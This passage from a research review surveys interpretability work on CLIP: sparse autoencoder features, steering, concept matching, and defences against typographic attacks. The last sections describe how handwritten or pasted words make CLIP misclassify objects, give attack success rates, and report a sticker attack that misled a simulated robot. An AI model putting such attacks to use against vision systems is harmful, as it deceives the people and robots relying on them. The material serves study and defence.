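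Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs of both types on every layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32. With a standard SAE, a typical image patch activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for a word in the language model GPT-2. Several hundred features are too many for a person to take in as a description of one patch.

To test what the features do, the team set one feature at a time to a very high strength on all patches and measured how CLIP's probabilities over a 5,000-word vocabulary changed. Their steerability score is based on the squared changes. A feature that moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words scores about $1/n$, so the threshold of 0.10 corresponds to roughly ten words or fewer. Of 12,000 features from a late layer, 1,322 passed. About 100 moved nearly all the probability onto one word. For example,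 a "dragon" feature made CLIP match almost any picture with "dragon". Other features had no visible effect or spread the probability over hundreds of words.

Steering SAE features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering neurons reached about 50. The proportion of steerable units was similar for both, so the SAE reaches more words mainly because it has many more units. A steerable feature also needn't be coherent. Joseph and colleagues point out that a feature promoting "carrot" and "organization" equally would still score well. But suppressing selected features improved results on practical tasks, including Waterbirds and defence against misleading words written in images.

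Turning a feature up far beyond its normal range shows what it can do, but not whether CLIP relies on it for ordinary pictures. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, estimated this reliance for each image. They trained Top-K SAEs with 30,000 features on the final class token of several CLIP models. If $y$ is the similarity between an image and a text, and $a_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, the feature's contribution is approximately

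$$R_j \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

This method estimates how much the similarity would drop if the feature were absent. A more common technique, the Logit Lens, only compares the feature's direction with the text vector, so its score is the same whether the feature is strong or weak in the picture. When the team deleted features in order of importance, the similarity fell faster with their ranking than with the Logit Lens ranking. Multiplying the Logit Lens score by the feature's strength worked about as well as the team's method.

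The team then looked for features that contributed a lot to a prediction but didn't seem related to it, and found hundreds. Many came from ambiguous words, text in the picture, quirks of the dataset, or compound nouns like "cabbage butterfly", where one word names something that needn't be in the picture. Larger models had the same problems.

They also found that a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors was more likely than text matching to rely on accidental correlations in its training data. In a skin cancer task, for example, it used background features of the photographs. A trained probe therefore recovers information that text matching misses, such as which object is red, but it can also learn shortcuts that text matching would not use.

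### Do the features match human concepts?

Papers that introduce SAEs for CLIP usually show a few features whose images are strikingly alike. It is less clear how typical these features are. One reason for doubt, which Rocchi and colleagues point out, is that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or training can produce very different dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well. They propose checking whether a few SAE features can be combined to recover the concepts of a supervised bottleneck. This check is only partial, because an SAE may also find real concepts that nobody labelled.

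A label can fit a feature without specifying exactly what the feature detects. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) note that a "dog" feature may respond to the whole animal or just to fur. They moved the crop of a picture by one patch and measured how far each feature's activation shifted in the area both crops shared. Some features' activations stayed on the same content while others moved around, which suggests that the latter features carry information about the whole image.

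Klotz, Dantas and colleagues published the most direct comparison with human concepts in June 2026, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs on CLIP's ViT-L/14 and on DINOv2, an image model trained without captions or labels. The human concepts were 312 annotated properties of birds in the CUB dataset, such as a striped breast, and the 80 object categories of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

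For each concept, the team looked for the feature with the highest F1 score. This score is high only if most pictures that activate the feature show the concept and most pictures of the concept activate the feature, so it also measures recall, which Goh and colleagues' plots had missed. Because an SAE may split one concept over several features, they also allowed groups of up to three. An algorithm picked the best feature, removed the pictures it accounted for, and looked for another feature to cover the rest.

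Groups of features matched the concepts better than single features did, but every SAE did much worse than a linear probe trained on the same vectors. CLIP's vectors therefore contain much more information about these concepts than the SAE features isolate. For example, the best feature for "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, with or without a ball. A feature for orange upper parts responded to birds with orange anywhere, although some mismatches were due to annotation errors.

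A feature can also match a concept because it responds to something that usually accompanies the concept. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one thing at a time, for example giving a bird a spotted breast or removing an umbrella from a street. After filtering, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The matched features should switch on when the concept appears and off when it disappears. They often did, but larger dictionaries could make them less reliable. For Top-K SAEs on birds, the match with the annotations kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Features matched to unrelated bird properties, which the edits should not have affected, also switched on or off in about 21% of cases.

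The study also checked whether interpretability measures give a trained SAE a better score than one with random weights, as a useful measure should. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other, was nearly the same for both. Another common measure, which checks whether images keep the same neighbours, gave the untrained SAE a better score. As with the random words, these results show that a score means little without a random baseline to compare it with.

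### Comparing CLIP's relatives with other models

These studies don't show whether contrastive training makes a model easier or harder to interpret than other training does. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), a psychophysics study by Zimmermann and colleagues, compared CLIP with other vision models by testing how well people could predict what activates individual units. It found that units were no easier to interpret with a larger model, more data, a different architecture or a different training method. But it tested only single units, and a feature may be spread over many units.

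Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues made a similar comparison with SAEs in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026). They studied SigLIP (a close relative of CLIP whose loss judges each image-caption pair separately), DINOv2, and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. For each model, they trained three types of SAE on patch activations from three collections of photographs. The types were standard, Top-K, and matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the feature that best explains what is left of the activation.

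Their main measure is an automated version of asking a person what a feature means:

1. Divide each picture into a grid of 16 squares, and have the vision-language model LLaVA describe each square.
2. Show a language model the descriptions for five pictures that strongly activate the feature, with the feature's strength in each square, and ask what the feature responds to.
3. Give a language model this explanation and the descriptions for ten new pictures, five of which strongly activate the feature, and ask it to predict the strengths.
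4. Compute the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanation predicts the feature perfectly. When the team shuffled the descriptions, the average dropped from 0.35 to about zero, so the method does pick up something real. The averages over about 200 features per SAE were:

| SAE type | Photographs | SigLIP | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
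| Standard | CUB (birds) | 0.352 | 0.162 | 0.349 |
| Standard | ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.355 | 0.211 | 0.280 |
| Standard | Caltech 101 | 0.252 | 0.151 | 0.205 |
| Top-K | CUB (birds) | 0.146 | 0.023 | 0.162 |
| Top-K | ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.059 | 0.051 | 0.082 |
| Top-K | Caltech 101 | 0.078 | 0.048 | 0.064 |
| Matching pursuit | CUB (birds) | 0.275 | 0.282 | 0.348 |
| Matching pursuit | ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.321 | 0.422 | 0.433 |
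| Matching pursuit | Caltech 101 | 0.276 | 0.383 | 0.376 |

SigLIP does better than the supervised model on all three collections with standard and Top-K SAEs, but worse on all three with matching pursuit. Which training method looks more interpretable therefore depends on the type of SAE.

The matching-pursuit rows arguably deserve more weight, because matching pursuit used at most 100 features per patch. The standard SAEs had about half of their 12,288 features active on every patch and the Top-K SAEs about a fifth, which is far too many for a readable description. With matching pursuit, SigLIP came last on every collection. But its scores leave out up to 36 of the 200 features, because their actual and predicted strengths were both zero throughout. This could easily have changed the order on the bird photographs, where SigLIP trails the supervised model by only 0.007.

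Chiaburu and colleagues also computed six other common measures, including sparsity, reconstruction quality and the monosemanticity score. Only three pairs of measures were strongly correlated, and two of those correlations were the opposite of what the theory behind SAEs predicts. The automated score and the monosemanticity score, which are both supposed to measure interpretability, were not strongly correlated with each other or with any other measure.

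Part of this disagreement may come from how the study computes monosemanticity. The formula adds up the similarities of images that activate the feature, but divides by the number of image pairs in the whole dataset. A feature that fires on 10 of 1,000 images would score below 0.0001 even if the ten were identical. The score therefore favours features that fire often. SigLIP's scores were always lower than the supervised model's, but the study measured image similarity with a different model in each case, so the scores aren't comparable.

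The team checked the automated score against human judgment in a survey of 21 people, 16 of whom gave usable answers. Participants did the same task as the language model for two features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 pictures, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The language model did better than the average participant on both features. This is encouraging, but both features came from DINOv2 and had obvious meanings, so the survey can't show whether the automated score works for obscure features or for any of SigLIP's.

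### Training CLIP to be sparse

In *Sparse CLIP* (January 2026), Qin, Venhoff and colleagues argue that some of these difficulties come from adding sparsity after training, and they present a version of CLIP that is sparse from the start. They added a ReLU after the final projection, so that no value can be negative, and made the joint embedding space 72 times wider, with 55,296 dimensions. Both changes were necessary, since in small trials the ReLU alone lowered accuracy and the extra width alone brought neither sparsity nor better accuracy.

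Qin and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 models on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. In the main model, only 0.66% of the dimensions are active for a typical image. It scored 77.1% on ImageNet, against 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison. Over six such benchmarks, however, it averaged 75.6% and the ordinary CLIP 75.1%. It was worse at finding the right image for a caption (43.7% against 45.5%). Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of a picture, whereas captions often mention several. Its wider projection adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, so they can't tell whether sparsity or size accounts for the gains.

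The dimensions are easier to name than SAE features because most respond to both images and text, whereas most features that SAEs had found in ordinary CLIP's joint space respond to only one. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and labelled each dimension with the words that activated it most. They could also see dimensions change meaning during training, with one responding first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham. Because these findings describe a new model, they don't directly explain the CLIP models already in use, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge.

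The evidence that the dimensions are more interpretable than SAE features comes from Clarity, the average similarity between images that activate the same feature. On ImageNet, a sparser version of the model scored 0.559, a published SAE for CLIP scored 0.519, and the average for the whole dataset was 0.485. The SAE was for the smaller ViT-B/32, so the models differ in size as well as in when sparsity was added.

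The more basic problem is that the image similarity scores came from OpenAI's CLIP. Since CLIP can mistake an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod, it could also rate a group of iPods and labelled apples as coherent. A measure based on CLIP may therefore miss confusions that CLIP models share. Dreyer and colleagues' search for unexpected features has a similar weakness, because another CLIP model labelled the features. So does Chiaburu and colleagues' automated score, because LLaVA, which wrote the descriptions, uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 to process images. Klotz and colleagues' comparison with human annotations largely avoids the problem, but it can only cover concepts that people have annotated.

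## Why written words override what CLIP sees

Researchers can test how well they understand CLIP by trying to explain one of its failures, find the parts responsible and repair them without breaking anything else. Typographic attacks, such as the "iPod" label on the apple, suit this test well because they are easy to produce and measure, and the training data plausibly explains why they work.

### Why CLIP learns to read

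Text in an image is often the easiest clue to the right caption, so contrastive training rewards CLIP for reading it. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports that 54.6% of the LAION-2B images in its analysis contain text, and that about 60% of those images have captions that repeat at least one of the words exactly. CLIP could therefore use written words to help match the image to its caption in roughly a third of the pairs.

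On products, signs and labels, the word usually sits next to the thing it names. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest that this is why CLIP confuses the two. Training doesn't penalize CLIP for treating the word as the object when they match, and an attack exploits this by pairing an object with a word that doesn't match it.

### How often attacks succeed

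*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test and uses real photographs. Nine people photographed objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, producing 1,162 pictures with 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. The model has to choose between the object's name and the written word, so every error means it chose the written word. For comparison, the team also covered the writing with the colour of the note.

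The written words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-style models. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 99.1% to 40.1%, which is worse than guessing, while the OpenCLIP version trained on LAION-2B still scored 62.5%. Models with smaller patches were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because small patches preserve letter shapes better. The number of parameters made no clear difference.

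Training data did make a difference. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 scored from 68.4% to 91.8% under attack, depending on the dataset. The model scored 88.7% when trained on an unfiltered web collection, but only 71.2% when trained on just the pairs from it that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 rated as good matches. Such a filter probably favours captions that repeat the words in the picture, so filtering data with one CLIP model can pass its reliance on written words to another.

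Even under attack, the encoder's output must contain a good deal of information about the objects. LLaVA's language model works from the output of an OpenAI ViT-L/14, which scored 33.9% on its own, yet the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 84.8%.

For systems that rely on CLIP's matching, the errors can have physical consequences. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) put stickers with an object's name in a simulated home where a robot was looking for that object. They had modified the robot so that CLIP could overrule its usual object detector, which isn't vulnerable in this way. In the 59 trials where they could attribute a failure to the stickers, the attack succeeded 67.8% of the time, and the robot sometimes picked up and delivered the wrong object.

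### Separating spelling from appearance

Materzyńska and colleagues found evidence that CLIP links written words to their meanings and can also recognise spelling separately. Using only the image encoder of ViT-B/32, they matched ImageNet photographs with pictures of the class names. The matches were right 10.6% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing, so the encoder represents a written word and its object somewhat alike. CLIP could also match pictures of random letter strings to the same strings as text. It found the right one among 20,000 in 62% of cases, compared with 76% for real words. Since the random strings have no meaning, CLIP must be able to recognise spelling without it.

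If spelling has its own directions in the joint embedding space, a linear map might remove them. The team trained a matrix $W$ that reduces CLIP's vectors from 512 dimensions to 256. Training pulls together the vectors of a photograph, the same photograph with a word on it, and its class name, and pushes apart vectors that share only a written word. A penalty on $\lVert I - WW^{\top}\rVert$ keeps the rows of $W$ nearly perpendicular and close to length 1, so $W$ discards some directions without distorting the rest.

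On 180 photographs of objects with misleading notes, the projection raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. It removed most of CLIP's reading ability, as accuracy at matching pictures of real words to their spelling fell from 76.3% to 1.4%. It also removed some visual information. ImageNet accuracy fell from 56.7% to 50.4%, and *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) reports that the projection lowered average accuracy on ten ordinary benchmarks from 61.6% to 49.5%. Part of the loss may come from halving the number of dimensions. Testing random projections of the same size would help show how much.

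Azuma and Matsui's method changes only the text input. They trained one artificial token to insert before each class name, such as before "dog" in "a photo of a dog". One loss trains the token so that CLIP correctly classifies pictures with misleading words, and another keeps CLIP's answers on clean pictures close to the original ones. Average accuracy on real attack photographs rose from 46.8% to 64.5%, while accuracy on the ordinary benchmarks fell by only 0.6 points.

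The image vectors did not change, so they must already have contained the information needed to recognise many of these objects. Image vectors also contained information about combinations of colours and shapes, which linear probes recovered but matching against captions missed.

### Switching off the heads that carry words

None of this shows where in the network CLIP processes written words. TEXTSPAN had found an attention head whose descriptions were all single letters, but that analysis covered only the last four layers. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) searched every layer of five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG.

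The researchers pasted wrong class names onto pictures from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the object and the other to identify the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose abruptly in the second half of the network. By the final layer, the word probe was over 99% accurate in every model. Accuracy on both tasks tended to rise after attention steps and fall after MLP steps, which suggested that attention heads were supplying the information.

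To find the heads responsible, the team added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured how much of the class token's attention to the picture went to the text:

$$T_{l,h} = \sum_{\text{images}} \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{text}} \alpha_i^{l,h}}{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} \alpha_i^{l,h}}$$

Suppose in one image the class token gives 50% of its attention to itself, 40% to the text and 10% to the other patches. The head scores 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, for that image. In ViT-B, a few heads scored far above the rest. All were in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy rose sharply only after the layers that contained them.

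The team then went down the ranking:

1. Take the next head and set its contribution to the class token to zero.
2. If this doesn't improve accuracy on pictures with misleading words, switch the head back on and try the next one. Stop after ten such failures in a row.
3. If accuracy on clean pictures is now at least one percentage point below the original model's, switch the head back on and stop.
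4. Otherwise, leave the head off and return to step 1.

This switched off 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B, 29 of 288 in ViT-L and 26 of 576 in ViT-bigG, or at most 10.1% of a model's heads. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures with pasted words rose by up to 22.06 points. On three sets of photographs with real handwritten notes, it rose by 9 to 31 points. The search for these heads had used only pasted text, so they seem to carry information about written words in general. Accuracy on clean pictures from three benchmarks fell by at most 1.7 points.

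Hufe and colleagues also tested whether these heads cause the errors by varying their attention instead of switching them off. They fixed the share of attention that the class token gives to itself at values from 0 to 1 and rescaled its attention to the patches to make up the remainder. The attack worked less often as attention to the patches decreased. In one example, a firearm with the word "banana" on it, the probability of the correct answer rose from 3.2% to 75.4%. This graded effect is stronger evidence that the heads cause the errors than the result of a single deletion, which might improve accuracy by disrupting the network in some unrelated way.

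The most text-focused head in ViT-B already seems to regulate itself in this way. It attends more to the image patches when a picture contains text, and many of the supposedly text-free pictures that activated it turned out to have watermarks or copyright notices.

Blurring any text that a detector finds in a picture is a much simpler defence than Dyslexify, and it gave higher accuracy under attack for all five models (79.6% against 68.8% for ViT-G). Blurring has to be repeated for every picture, whereas switching off heads, as Dyslexify does, adds no computation once the search for them is done. Dyslexify matters more as a test of an explanation for the failure than as a practical defence.

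### Finding the heads without labels

An attention head may attend to text but pass on other information. To examine this output, Liu, Ye and colleagues trained a sparse dictionary for every head in the last fifth of the network (*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, November 2026). The dictionaries resemble Top-K SAEs, but they predict what the whole attention layer adds to the residual stream instead of reconstructing their own input. Each feature reads from only one head, so a head's features can be scored together.

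The first score is Clarity, the image-similarity measure also used for Sparse CLIP. A feature for written text responds to book covers, shop signs and watermarks, which otherwise have little in common, so the team selected heads with unusually low Clarity. This is a problem for researchers who use Clarity to measure interpretability, because a feature that responds to writing has an understandable meaning but still gets a low score.

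The second score measures how much text supports a feature. Let $g_i$ be the match between the feature and the information the head takes from token $i$. The feature's strength is $\sum_k \alpha_k g_k$, and raising the attention score of token $i$ slightly, before the weights are normalised, changes this strength at the rate

$$r_i = \alpha_i\left(g_i - \sum_k \alpha_k g_k\right)$$

The team pasted text along one edge of each picture, set negative values of $r_i$ to zero, and averaged the rest separately over text patches ($\bar r_{\text{text}}$) and other patches ($\bar r_{\text{other}}$). The score, $\bar r_{\text{text}}/(\bar r_{\text{text}}+\bar r_{\text{other}})$, is 1 if only text patches support the feature and 0.5 if text and other patches support it equally.

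The team then made the class token attend only to itself in the selected heads. The table gives average accuracy over five OpenCLIP models. RTA-100 is Azuma and Matsui's set of 1,000 attack images, Disentangling is the set from Materzyńska and colleagues, and PAINT has 110 photographs. For the "conditional" rows, the team suppressed a head only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output on text-free pictures.

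| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify (rerun) | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Text score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Clarity, conditional | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| Text score, conditional | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% |

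Both scores beat the rerun of Dyslexify on RTA-100 and Disentangling, though Dyslexify's original published average for PAINT, 72.2%, is higher than both. In the largest model, ViT-bigG/14, suppressing the low-Clarity heads lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points on the half of the pictures reserved for evaluation, a loss that the averages don't show. Conditional suppression reduced the loss to 0.4 points but gave less protection.

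As a control, the team suppressed 20 random sets of late heads in each model, each the same size as the set Clarity selected. On average, this changed accuracy under attack by between −5.1 and +7.9 points, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 3.9 to 11.6 points. Suppressing the low-Clarity heads raised accuracy under attack by 12.8 to 23.3 points. In ViT-bigG/14, however, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the low-Clarity set.

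The dictionaries may not be necessary for finding the heads. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, used random directions instead of learned features and averaged 71.7% on RTA-100, slightly above the dictionary method. In the November paper, a text score computed directly from each head, with no dictionary, also ranked heads slightly better than the dictionary-based score. But Clarity does seem to benefit from separate dictionaries, since its rankings became much worse with a shared one.

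The heads' exact role is also less clear than the name "typographic heads" suggests. In ViT-B/16, replacing the pasted words with scrambled letter shapes gave almost the same ranking of heads (a rank correlation of 0.98), so the score picks out heads that respond to writing whether or not it is readable. Even a blank border in place of the text gave a ranking that partly predicted which heads mattered, so some of them may respond to borders as well as writing. In ViT-H/14, borders without text worked poorly, but the best ranking correlated at only 0.40 with the measured effects of suppressing each head.

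### The cost to reading

Suppressing these heads also makes CLIP worse at recognizing written words. Hufe and colleagues tested their altered models on IIIT5K, a collection of cropped pictures of words, where the task was to pick the right word from a short list. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and ViT-H's from 63.5% to 51.3%. ViT-H's remaining accuracy suggests that other parts of the network also carry information about words.

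With the random-direction method, the five models still chose the written word for 13% to 23% of the RTA-100 pictures, compared with 31% to 46% without it. Researchers have found an important route by which words reach the class token, but they can't yet explain all the errors.

The approach also did little for newer vision-language models with their own image encoders. In the November paper, accuracy under attack rose by about one to two points for most Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL models and hardly changed for InternVL3.5. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones on the easy and medium questions.

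Conditional suppression preserves accuracy on pictures without text, but it doesn't ensure that CLIP can still read useful text. Suppression depends on how strongly a head responds, and a pharmacy's sign could trigger it just as a misleading note would, even though the sign is the best evidence of what the building is. Liu and colleagues left measuring how much suppression impairs reading for future work.
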